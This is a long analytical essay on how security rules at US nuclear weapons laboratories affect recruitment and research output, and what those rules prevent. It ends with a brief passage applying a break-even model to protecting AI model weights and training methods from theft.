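Foreign students rose from 16% of total staff at DOE's unclassified laboratories in 1996 to 19% in 2000, according to Hamre's 2002 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. This is evidence against the idea that DOE's new rules scared foreigners away from the whole system, which should have lowered their share.

The figure rules out a general exodus of foreign students by 2000, but it is less informative about narrower effects. Students come for a short time, and many had probably arrived, or at least applied, before the crackdown. The share could also have risen because other staff left. Because the share combines all nationalities, a rise in European students could hide a drop in Chinese students. Hamre used the number to illustrate how international science had become.

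This figure is consistent with the reports from Los Alamos. Together they suggest that the damage was concentrated at the laboratories where the scandals happened and among the people who felt under suspicion.

### Pay, contractors and dismissals

Any lasting damage to the recruitment of weapons specialists should have been visible a few years later. In 2005 GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* judged that the weapons contractors' efforts to recruit and keep staff with critical skills had been generally effective, although they still faced slow clearances and a shrinking pool of technically trained people. GAO was also worried that a change of contractor could affect recruitment. A new contractor may change pensions and other benefits, which staff had ranked second only to interesting work in the 1998 survey, so a change of contractor is a serious alternative to security as an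 explanation for departures.

In 2012 GAO reported that each weapons site concentrated on competitive pay and benefits to attract critical staff. This suggests that managers thought they were losing people over pay and benefits, though they may have focused on these only because contractors can raise salaries but can't shorten federal background investigations. More recently, Werber, Klotz and colleagues, in *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?*, pointed to an unfavourable age structure and intense competition for particular skills. Both would make recruitment difficult under any security rules.

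These studies mostly concern people who can hold a clearance. They are good evidence that the rules have not driven most US citizens out of the weapons programme, but they provide little evidence about the foreign postdoctoral researchers the Fellows worried about.

None of the work described here isolates the effect of security rules. The 1998 survey did not list security, Baker and Hamilton studied several shocks at once, and the boycott involved both security and discrimination. A better test is now possible, because the ban of April 2025 applies at the weapons laboratories but not at the science laboratories. A researcher could compare job-offer acceptance rates at the two groups of laboratories before and after the ban, counting only people it does not cover, such as Indian citizens and naturalised Chinese Americans. If strict rules put off people they do not exclude, acceptance rates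 should have fallen more at the weapons laboratories.

The DOE dismissals of February 2025 could distort the comparison, because they came only two months before the ban took effect and news of them could have made even contractors' staff reconsider jobs that depend on DOE. Comparing two groups of laboratories would remove the effect common to both, but not the effect of differences in their budgets, since funding for weapons and funding for open science often change separately.

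### Scientists of Chinese descent and the China Initiative

Much larger numbers are available for US science as a whole. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of university scientists, often over undisclosed ties to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), by Yu Xie and four colleagues, used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to find people with Chinese surnames who had left the country, meaning that they first published from a US institution and later from one abroad.

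Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published paper, reports 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and departures increased by 75% after the initiative began. The share of departing scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

But departures were already rising before 2018. If the 75% compares 2021 with the last year before the initiative, the earlier year had about 1,500 departures, two thirds more than 2010. China was investing heavily in science and offering returning researchers money and prestige. The later years also include the pandemic and a wave of anti-Asian violence in the United States.

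These figures are also counts rather than rates, and the number of scientists who could leave was growing. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that their number had grown by an average of about 10% a year since 2000. If the number of all scientists of Chinese descent had grown that fast, a constant rate of leaving would have raised annual departures from 900 to nearly 2,600 by 2021. The whole group probably grew more slowly than the computer science professors did, so this is an upper limit on what growth can explain. Growth also can't explain the shift towards China.

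Growth alone could explain why nearly half of the professors had seven years' experience or less, so this figure does not show that tensions had driven out older colleagues, as the same study suggests. A group growing by 10% a year almost doubles in seven years, so about half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left. The study also counted only professors still in their posts, so it cannot show how many had gone.

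Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 university researchers of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the United States and 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The respondents were a convenience sample (people the survey happened to reach who chose to answer), and Xie and colleagues accept that its biases probably exaggerate the harm. Having thought about leaving also doesn't mean a researcher will leave, and 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology.

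### From universities to laboratories

The survey is only an indirect guide to the effect of laboratory rules, as its more detailed answers show. Stanford SCCEI reports that, of the 445 people who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% were afraid of legal liability for mistakes on forms. They feared prosecution over what they had thought was paperwork. A laboratory scientist who fails a foreign-national review usually loses access or a job offer, which harms their career but does not threaten them with prison. Applicants to the laboratories also know about the vetting, so scientists who find it intolerable may never have joined.

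Investigations at universities could also cut off a scientist's funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, a study of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, includes interviews with 12 scientists. Two had lost their funding from the agency for several years. Most of the 12 had past, current or planned collaborations with China and were reluctant to start or continue such projects. Such caution could easily spread to a laboratory where a Chinese co-author means extra forms. But a university scientist can often keep the job by dropping the collaboration, while a Chinese citizen at a weapons laboratory cannot avoid the ban by changing collaborators.

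University data could overstate the effect of laboratory rules because they reflect a fear of prosecution that ordinary access rules don't create. They could also understate it because they leave out people whom a laboratory would refuse to admit. The university cases most resemble Los Alamos in 2000, when scientists were dealing with FBI agents and a grand jury as well as new rules.

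## Do security rules slow research, and by how much?

Scientists who stay at a laboratory may still get less done because of its security rules. Nobody seems to have measured that loss directly at the DOE laboratories. The 2015 commission counted audits and inspections but not the hours they took, and the other panels relied mostly on what staff told them. The other evidence comes from two episodes at Los Alamos, which are hard to generalise from, and some statistical studies of patents and university science, which measure effects more carefully but under different rules.

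### Wartime Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, thought compartmentalisation was the heart of security. His rule, according to his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, was that people should know everything they needed for their job "and nothing else". He believed this also sped up the work by keeping scientists from getting distracted by other people's problems.

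The physicist Edward Condon became associate director of Los Alamos in spring 1943 and resigned after about six weeks. Groves had just reprimanded the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, for discussing plutonium production with the head of the Chicago laboratory that was working on it. Condon wrote that such a policy made an extremely difficult job harder, and that he found the extreme concern with security "morbidly depressing". But he admitted that he didn't know how much enemy espionage there was, and he thought he would be more useful at his old employer, Westinghouse.

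Under the compromise Oppenheimer got, scientific staff inside Los Alamos could discuss the whole problem, and they heard about other groups' progress at a weekly colloquium. Groves accepted this reluctantly. Contact with the outside stayed very restricted, and army censors read the mail.

Free discussion probably helped in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that the planned design for a plutonium bomb would not work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design within weeks. This would presumably have taken longer if most of his scientists had first had to learn about the problem.

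The one anecdote with numbers comes from *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. He recalled a group of young army technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, until Oppenheimer got permission to tell them. By Feynman's account, the group had taken nine months to do three problems, and then did nine problems in three months. Feynman credited this ninefold increase in speed to telling them the purpose of the work. However, the technicians had also invented better methods and started working at night, Feynman himself had taken charge, and most teams get faster with practice, so some of the gain would have come anyway.

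Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, gave a much larger estimate, telling Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months. He believed that different people held the facts showing the country could make enough uranium-235 for a weapon, and that the rules stopped them from putting those facts together. If he was right, secrecy slows research mainly by preventing new ideas, and the time spent on procedures is minor by comparison. But Szilard had quarrelled with Groves throughout the war, and his figure depends on guesses about what officials would have decided and how fast industry could have built the plants if everyone had known more.

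Both supporters and critics of strict security rules can cite the Manhattan Project. The project as a whole succeeded under compartmentalisation, but Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, succeeded after Oppenheimer relaxed it there. No comparable laboratory worked on the same problem under different rules, so it is impossible to tell how much the rules mattered. Los Alamos also had a wartime budget, an extraordinary staff and an enemy to beat, any of which could have made up for bad rules. And its success does not show that the openness was worth the risk, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was one of its scientists.

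### The 2004 stand-down

Sixty years later, on 16 July 2004, the director of Los Alamos, Peter Nanos, suspended all of the laboratory's work except critical activities. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), staff had reported two classified computer disks missing on 7 July, and a week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials told GAO that employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened.

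The disks had never existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that two employees had falsified an inventory sheet that listed the disks. Nanos said someone had signed the sheet although nobody had taken an inventory.

Safety was at least as important a cause of the stand-down as security. GAO lists eleven accidents in the fifteen months before it, including two in which electricity nearly killed workers and one in which plutonium contaminated two employees. The laboratory's reportable safety, security and environmental incidents rose from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. Nobody can say how much of the stand-down Nanos would have ordered if the disks had been the only problem.

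Most staff were back at their normal work within about a month, but the most hazardous and secret work took much longer. The laboratory and NNSA sorted 384 activities by risk:

| Risk level | Activities | When they could resume normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work and unclassified computing | 341 | 75% by 31 July 2004, all by 18 August |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December |
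| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | 21% by 25 October, 78% by 3 February 2005, all by 27 May |

Some of the high-risk work, including explosive tests for urgent weapons programmes, carried on throughout under special supervision.

Los Alamos put the cost of the stand-down at $121 million, while NNSA gave an upper bound of $370 million. The laboratory spent about $2 billion in fiscal 2004, so the stand-down cost about 6% of a year's spending by the laboratory's estimate and over 18% at NNSA's upper bound.

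Most of the gap comes from how the laboratory and NNSA counted people who had resumed only some of their work. GAO illustrates this with an imaginary unit that costs $10,000 a day in labour and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory's method would count $6,000 a day as lost. Once the moderate-risk work resumed too, it would count $1,000. NNSA's method would count the full $10,000 until the last activity restarted. NNSA also added a share of management and support costs, which would have brought the laboratory's figure to about $155 million.

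GAO concluded that neither estimate was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how its staff spent their time. When NNSA asked it to reconstruct the records from October 2004 on, the laboratory replied that this would take over 16,000 hours. The laboratory also had a motive to keep the estimate low. The Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure* reported that the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, objected that NNSA had included millions in unrelated costs. NNSA later proposed that the university pay $14.3 million of the bill.

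Both estimates measure the cost of staff time, which is different from lost research. Some scientists who couldn't use their equipment wrote papers or caught up on work they had put off, so the laboratory got something for their salaries. But neither figure includes the later cost of delays or of fixing 3,047 less urgent problems found in the reviews. Sandia, which relies on Los Alamos for a component, couldn't build 300 neutron generators at $75,000 each.

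Managers told GAO that almost all of the programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. The refurbishment of the W76, a submarine missile warhead, passed its final design review three months late but kept its production date. Only one major date in the weapons programme slipped, by six months, for an x-ray machine that images mock weapons as they implode. Open research suffered least, although a magnet laboratory had to send visiting scientists home and lost at least 135 days of magnet time.

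Some losses were permanent or took longer to make up. A demonstration for a plant that would dismantle plutonium weapon cores started up to 18 months late and cost an extra $14 million. NASA got 23 new heat sources for its spacecraft instead of 36 and had to use older ones. Los Alamos cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without the training.

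The weapons programmes caught up by dropping less important tests, cutting the time for analysing results and using up the slack in their schedules. People who ran computer simulations worked overtime. The managers said that later tests had come out as predicted, so the shortcuts had done no harm so far, though they had an obvious interest in reporting a recovery. Their experience suggests that a laboratory can recover from an interruption of several months. It is a poor guide to the effect of permanent rules, because overtime cannot make up for delays that recur every year.

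A smaller event the same month shows the cost of security separately from safety. On 23 July the Deputy Secretary of Energy ordered every DOE site that used classified removable disks to stop using them until it had counted and secured them. Sites other than Los Alamos reported costs of $13.2 million. Livermore and Sandia accounted for $7.3 million of this, while four science laboratories (Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest) reported about $0.4 million between them. GAO couldn't verify the figures, which cover things like inventories and training but not delayed research. But they support the view that the cost of protecting secrets falls mostly on the sites that have them.

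Critics of strict rules also can't easily cite the stand-down as evidence, because it happened after people broke the rules. Los Alamos officials told GAO that the laboratory had enough regulations and that staff knew them, but that staff had long regarded the precautions as cumbersome and unnecessary. The Hamre commission would have replied that rules scientists don't respect are bad rules. Either way, a few careless people cost the laboratory at least $121 million, and estimates of the cost of compliance should account for the shutdowns it prevents.

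### Inventions under secrecy orders

The strongest statistical evidence on secrecy comes from the Second World War. The US patent office ordered inventors to keep over 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25, and lifted most of the orders together on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret.

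One part of the study compares firms' patenting before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications that the government sealed. The estimates imply that a firm with all its applications in a technology sealed would be 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology in 1946–50 than a similar firm with hardly any sealed. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The effect came mainly from small firms and firms without government research contracts. Some of them may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts this because large firms would have found that switch easier.

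The effect on later inventions was harder to measure because officials had sealed the more important applications, so secret patents had more citations than ordinary ones. Gross therefore compared secret patents with each other. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 came out within months. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference between ordinary patents from the same years.

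Most of that gap came from inventions that would normally have followed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work without permanently suppressing the original ideas. Products were similarly delayed. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest US chemical maker, but by 1949 they were as common there as terms from other patents.

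Gross's most relevant result for the weapons laboratories is that longer secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations among firms with wartime government research contracts. These firms could get permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and they had a customer for it. Weapons scientists are in much the same position because they have cleared colleagues who can build on secret work and a government that pays for it. This is some reason to think secrecy does less harm inside a large cleared community than outside one, though there could be an effect too small to show up in these data.

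The study has other limits. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947. Examiners chose most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions are related, not that one inventor learned from the other. The total effect of the secrecy orders on American invention is unknown. Gross notes that the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Tension with China and scientific output

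Research on recent US–China tension covers far more scientists, but is less directly related to the laboratories' rules. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compares 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. From 2019 to 2021, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer life-science papers than if they had kept pace with the comparison group. Citations to their work fell by about 10%.

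The small drop in papers is easier to interpret than the larger drop in citations, which could mean that the research got worse or that other scientists became wary of citing it. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, since two of the three later years were 2020 and 2021, and China's closures may have hurt its collaborators more than other scientists. But the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money or on work with China. Scientists interviewed for the study described losing access to equipment in China. They also described having to check constantly with university administrators about changing rules, which is the kind of daily friction that staff at the DOE laboratories complain about.

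*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses data only up to 2019, which avoids the effects of the pandemic. The study used names to identify ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, matched them with others who had similar records, and compared the groups before and after 2016, when relations with China began to worsen. The ethnically Chinese researchers became 8–11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The productivity of researchers in China who had relied on American science did not fall significantly.

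The 8–11% figure is not an estimate of the effect of security rules. The changes began around 2016, before most of the formal measures, and also affected people the measures hardly targeted, such as Chinese Americans and researchers with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues conclude that a sense of hostility had a larger effect than the rules themselves. If so, a laboratory that relaxed its rules might not recover the lost work.

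The two studies seem to differ on the role of ethnicity. Flynn and colleagues find that it has a large effect, but the NIH study found that total citations fell by nearly the same amount for Asian and non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors. The studies cover different fields and years, which may explain the difference. Until someone resolves this, it is safer to say that output fell by 2% to 11% in the groups most exposed to the tension than to pick one number.

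Counting papers can also miss a change in what scientists work on. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal money a year than the second and moved further from their usual topics. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

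Changing topic protected some researchers from losing money, but not in the most sensitive fields, such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology. It also tended to lead to fewer citations. A physicist at a DOE laboratory who gives up a restricted subject might publish as many papers as before, but the restricted subject would have one fewer physicist working on it.

### A worked estimate of lost research time

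None of these studies shows how much time an ordinary year of clearances and compliance takes from a laboratory. The following sum is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose a group doing classified work has 100 researchers, 20 of whom are new each year. Each new hire waits nine months for a clearance and is half as productive as usual in the meantime. A person-year is one researcher's work for a year, so the loss is:

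20 × 0.75 years × 0.5 = 7.5 person-years

That leaves 92.5 person-years. If everyone spends 5% of the remaining time on security compliance, such as handling classified documents and switching between networks, the group loses another 4.6. The total loss is 12.1 person-years out of 100, or about 12%.

| Assumption changed, with the others as above | Research time lost |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1% |
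| Clearances take 4 months | 8.2% |
| Clearances take 12 months | 14.5% |
| 10 new hires a year instead of 20 | 8.6% |
| Compliance takes 2% of remaining time | 9.4% |
| Compliance takes 10% of remaining time | 16.8% |
| New hires are fully productive while they wait | 5.0% |
| New hires do nothing useful while they wait | 19.3% |

The productivity of people waiting for clearances matters most. Nobody has measured it, and it could move the total from 5% to 19%. Laboratories can count their new hires and time their clearances, and the nine-month wait assumed here is already a little longer than recent figures suggest. How much a physicist gets done during the wait depends on whether there is good unclassified work to do. On these numbers, the discretionary research money that the 2015 commission wanted could save more time than moderately faster clearances.

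Turnover also affects how much time is lost, since each person usually waits for a clearance only once. Hiring 20 people a year into a group of 100 implies that they stay for five years on average, so the wait takes up 7.5% of each person's time there. For someone who stays twenty years, it takes up less than 2%. A rule that makes people leave sooner increases the time lost to clearances, because the laboratory has to replace them. At a science laboratory where hardly anyone needs a clearance, only compliance time is lost, probably less than 5% for most staff.

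The sum leaves out several effects that could be larger than any it includes. It treats all researchers as interchangeable, although one delayed specialist can hold up a whole team. It also omits the ideas that Szilard thought compartmentalisation had prevented and the losses that the rules prevent.

The calculation also leaves out people the laboratory never hired. If the best candidate goes elsewhere and the second best takes the job, the group still has 100 researchers and the calculation shows no loss. It also doesn't count people who never entered the country's pool of scientists. Flynn and colleagues roughly estimate that 5,760 Chinese students who would otherwise have started science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2016 and 2019 did not.

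## What do stricter rules prevent?

Security rules that take up a tenth of a laboratory's research time are worthwhile if they keep a rival from stealing years of work, but wasteful if they prevent nothing. The evidence on what the rules prevent is even thinner than the evidence on how much they slow research. The clearest numbers come from a calculation about an imaginary workforce, and the best-documented losses at Los Alamos since 1999 look more like carelessness than espionage.

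### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

DOE began screening staff with polygraphs in 1999 and soon asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the test worked. The National Research Council responded with *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which drew on 57 studies. In all of them, examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening is harder because the examiner asks general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may be unsure of the answer.

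A polygraph records signs of stress such as heart rate. Innocent people get nervous too, so examiners have to choose how strong a reaction counts as failing. To show the effect of that choice, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, although the research suggests a polygraph is less accurate than that.

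| Result | Test set to catch most spies | Test set to cut false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

When the test is set to catch most spies, 1,606 people fail and somebody has to investigate them all, though only about one in 200 is a spy. If each investigation keeps an innocent employee away from work for three months (an assumption that is not in the calculation), the employer loses about 400 person-years, or 4% of a year's work. Setting the test to reduce false alarms avoids nearly all of that loss, but eight spies pass the polygraph and stay in their jobs.

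Spies are so rare that nearly everyone flagged at the sensitive setting would be innocent. If the 10,000 included one spy instead of ten, the test would still flag about 1,600 innocent people. Doctors can follow up a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It also warned that a trained spy might be able to beat the test.

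It did think screening might deter spies, discourage unsuitable applicants and prompt confessions. These benefits depend on people believing the test works, however accurate it is, so a well-publicised report on its failings may have reduced them.

In April 2003, DOE at first proposed to keep its existing polygraph programme unchanged, citing the fighting in Iraq and the war on terrorism, according to the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006). Most public comments were critical, and some managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. The final rule, in force from 30 October 2006, ended general screening without a specific cause. DOE can still require a test if a review finds signs of hidden foreign ties, if another agency insists on one before sharing its work, or after a particular incident. It also tests some people at random,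 for deterrence. It may not punish anyone or refuse access based on the test result alone.

DOE estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would face a polygraph test in 2006–07, compared with more than 20,000 under the earlier plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the same triggers for testing.

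### Losses at Los Alamos after the crackdown

DOE tightened its rules in 1999, and Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives the following spring. The drives held unencrypted nuclear weapons data for the emergency team that disables nuclear devices. On 7 May 2000, team members went to protect the drives from a wildfire and found them missing, but the laboratory's director did not hear of it until 1 June.

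The FBI never established who had moved the drives. It found no evidence of outside involvement or harm to national security, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001). One official theorized that somebody had been afraid to come forward and dropped them behind the copier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. But the director conceded that any of the 26 people with unrestricted access to the vault could have taken the drives home and copied them unnoticed, as Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000) reported.

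DOE responded with encryption and with vaults that would always have a guard or a working alarm. More cases followed, and GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (January 2008) includes several of them.

| When it came to light | What was missing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Two hard drives | Someone with access moved them and later put them back |
| November 2003 | Nine disks or similar items | Staff had destroyed them before an office move |
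| May 2004 | One item | Staff had destroyed it without the right paperwork |
| July 2004 | Two disks | The disks never existed; staff had entered bar codes in advance |
| October 2006 | A thumb drive and several hundred pages | A contractor's archivist had taken them home |

In the last case, the archivist was scanning old classified documents in a vault. On 27 July 2006 she printed some, copied others to a thumb drive and carried them out in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007). Nearly twelve weeks later, local police found the drive during a drug search aimed at her roommate. Swartz reported in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced* that she had wanted to catch up on work and received two years' probation. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention her passing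 the material to anyone else.

In 1999 the Energy Secretary had already ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified files onto unclassified devices. In *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, DOE's inspector general, Friedman, found that Los Alamos had not disabled a single port on the classified computers where the archivist was scanning. Many of the laboratory's 2,700 other classified work areas also had open ports. Friedman considered human failure the key component. A stricter rule would have added little, since enforcing the 1999 order would have kept classified files off the thumb drive, though it would not have stopped the printouts.

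GAO counted 57 incidents at Los Alamos between October 2002 and June 2007 that compromised or might have compromised classified information, an average of one a month. The information was weapons data in 37 of them. The total includes both confirmed and suspected disclosures, so it is not a count of thefts.

In the 2000 and 2006 cases, the suspects were people the laboratory had allowed into the vault. The bans on foreign nationals would have prevented neither case. Keeping fewer classified items probably helps more. Los Alamos officials told GAO that since June 2006 they had destroyed about 1.4 million old classified documents and cut the number of disks and similar items they had to track from 87,000 to 4,472. This protects against both careless staff and spies, and it probably wouldn't slow research much. Reported incidents then fell, but GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether the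 drop would last.

According to Military.com's *Labs* (2004), DOE's inspector general found foreign nationals working on secret research at Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge in violation of the rules, though he had no direct evidence that any secret got out.

Some insiders do mean harm. The Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014) describes a former contract employee who went to prison for a year and a day after passing classified weapons data to someone she believed was a Venezuelan official. Such people are probably underrepresented among known cases, because spies try harder to avoid detection than an archivist with a backlog does. Either kind of insider can use an open computer port to remove data.

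### What returning scientists take home

Scientists also take what they have learned with them when they leave, and no inventory can track that knowledge. The main public evidence of this at Los Alamos is Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022). It identifies at least 162 scientists who worked at the laboratory and returned to China between 1987 and 2021, an average of fewer than five a year. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff.

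Strider, a private company, sells intelligence about such risks. Its representative Greg Levesque told Federal News Network that the company works from open sources, and that the project grew out of a newspaper article about a "club" of unnamed former Los Alamos scientists doing military research in China. Strider's web page on the report also offers advice on protecting "your organization", so the company gains from readers' alarm. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Strider's interpretation, but less of a reason to doubt its list of careers, which others can check against public records.

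Several of the careers are worrying. Chen Shiyi, a turbulence expert, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos and later directed a state laboratory that, according to Strider, played a key role in developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle. Other returnees worked on jet engines and quieter submarines. Chinese government talent programmes selected at least 90 of the 113 former staff and postdoctoral researchers, so China was willing to pay for their return.

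Most of what these scientists took home was probably unclassified. Handing over classified designs would have been illegal, and Strider does not suggest that anyone broke the law. It accepts that the visitors and postdoctoral researchers, who make up 91% of the list, had no access to the most sensitive work. But at least one of the permanent staff had held a Q clearance, and someone with that clearance could still remember classified information after leaving. Zhao Yusheng, who was on the permanent staff until 2012, had received US funding for research that included warheads designed to penetrate deep underground. A postdoctoral researcher he had sponsored later filed a Chinese defence patent on similar technology. Strider calls the American research "sensitive", which could mean that it was classified or only that it had military uses.

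Members of Congress read more into the Strider report than it alleges. Their letter (Office of Rep. Waltz, 2022) cites the 162 scientists right after a claim that China acquires civilian technologies illicitly, but the report does not accuse the people it names of doing this.

The list is also weak evidence for any particular rule. It leaves out the Chinese scientists who stayed in the United States, doesn't account for what the returnees contributed at Los Alamos, and can't show what they would have learned elsewhere. A turbulence researcher whom Los Alamos turns away can study turbulence at an American university, as one Russian did in 1999, so excluding him protects only the knowledge he couldn't get elsewhere. If exclusion leads a Chinese scientist to return home sooner, China benefits from his skills earlier.

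A narrower rule requiring laboratories to ask about funding before offering a place might catch some of the cases, since at least ten of the visitors and postdoctoral researchers came on a Chinese government scholarship that obliged them to return to China. DOE's later ban on joining talent programmes would do less, because a scientist can wait until he leaves the laboratory to join one.

### Why the record cannot settle the question

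Suppose a laboratory tightens a rule and then discovers no thefts for ten years. The rule may have deterred every spy, no spy may have been interested, or one may have copied everything without being caught. The laboratory's files would look the same in all three cases. Baker and Hamilton had this problem with the hard drives. They called the potential damage extreme but could not say whether there had been any, because nobody knew where the drives had been.

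A rise in recorded incidents is just as hard to interpret. A laboratory that starts counting its disks properly will find some missing, even if it is losing fewer than before. Harsh penalties can lower the recorded number by discouraging reports. In 2004 union officials said many Los Alamos employees kept quiet about missing drives because they feared retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*. Zero tolerance may therefore have improved the statistics while making real losses harder to find.

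In 2006, DOE cut the number of people facing a polygraph screening test by about 90%. We can't tell how this affected spying, because there is no reliable count of spies before and after the change. The Congressional Research Service describes a government-funded study from the same year which concluded that more data on actual security compromises would be "exceptionally useful".

Inspectors can test some rules directly. They can try to copy a file, or remove a disk and see how long it takes anyone to notice. Friedman's check of the ports was a test of this kind. Such tests can show whether a barrier works, but not how many people would try to get past it.

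### The break-even test

One way to compare the two sides is to measure both in months of lead, meaning the time by which a country is ahead of a rival in some technology. A rule pays when the lead it saves from theft exceeds the lead it costs in slower work:

(chance of theft without the rule − chance with it) × months of lead lost in a theft > months of delay

Take a five-year project, with these assumptions:

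- The rule delays the project by 3 months.
- A theft would cost 24 months of lead.
- The rule cuts the chance of a theft from 20% to 10%.

The rule then saves 0.10 × 24 = 2.4 months on average but loses 3 months, so it loses more time than it saves. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result.

| Assumption changed, with the others as above | Lead saved (months) | Lead lost (months) | Does the rule pay? |
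|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3 | No |
| The chance of theft falls to 5% | 3.6 | 3 | Yes |
| A theft would cost 36 months | 3.6 | 3 | Yes |
| A theft would cost 6 months, because the rival is close behind | 0.6 | 3 | No |
| The rule covers only the most sensitive work: half a month's delay, and the chance of theft falls to 14% | 1.4 | 0.5 | Yes |

The last row illustrates the argument for risk-based security. The narrow rule prevents fewer thefts than the broad one, but it takes so much less time that its net benefit is greater. This holds only if officials can tell in advance which work is the most sensitive.

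A 3-month delay over five years is 5% of that time. As a rough comparison, Los Alamos budgeted about $188 million for safeguards and security in fiscal 2007, or 7% of its total budget, according to a second GAO report published in June 2008. That figure includes protecting plutonium but not the time scientists spent on compliance.

Laboratories could estimate the delay if they kept better records. The change in the chance of theft is much harder to estimate, for the reasons above, so it may be more useful to calculate how large a reduction would justify the delay. In the example, the rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of theft by 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5 percentage points. Supporters of the rule can then explain why they expect a reduction at least that large, even though a spy who finds one route closed may try another.

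The test suits technologies that two countries are racing to develop, but it works badly for secrets such as those on the missing hard drives. A terrorist group that learned how the United States disables nuclear devices would not be in a technology race, and no length of lead would make up for the harm. For information like that, even a slight reduction in the chance of theft could justify a long delay. The weapons laboratories hold a lot of it, and most of the science laboratories hold very little.

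## How security measures would slow AI model development

Because AI developers are in a race, it makes sense to apply the break-even test, which compares the lead a security measure saves with the lead it loses. The result depends on what the measure protects. Model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, are files that very few people need to copy. The methods for training a good model are ideas that hundreds of staff remember and use every day. A developer can therefore guard the weights closely without disturbing most of its research, but protecting the methods requires limiting what its researchers tell each other.

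### Files and ideas

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) roughly estimates this difference. It supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superhuman AI. The project is a nonprofit research group. Dean estimated that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes a month out of a data centre to steal a frontier model's weights, but only 1 kilobyte, or about 170 words, to steal a useful share of the month's best new methods. Dean put the ratio at about a million, but these figures give a ratio of about two billion.

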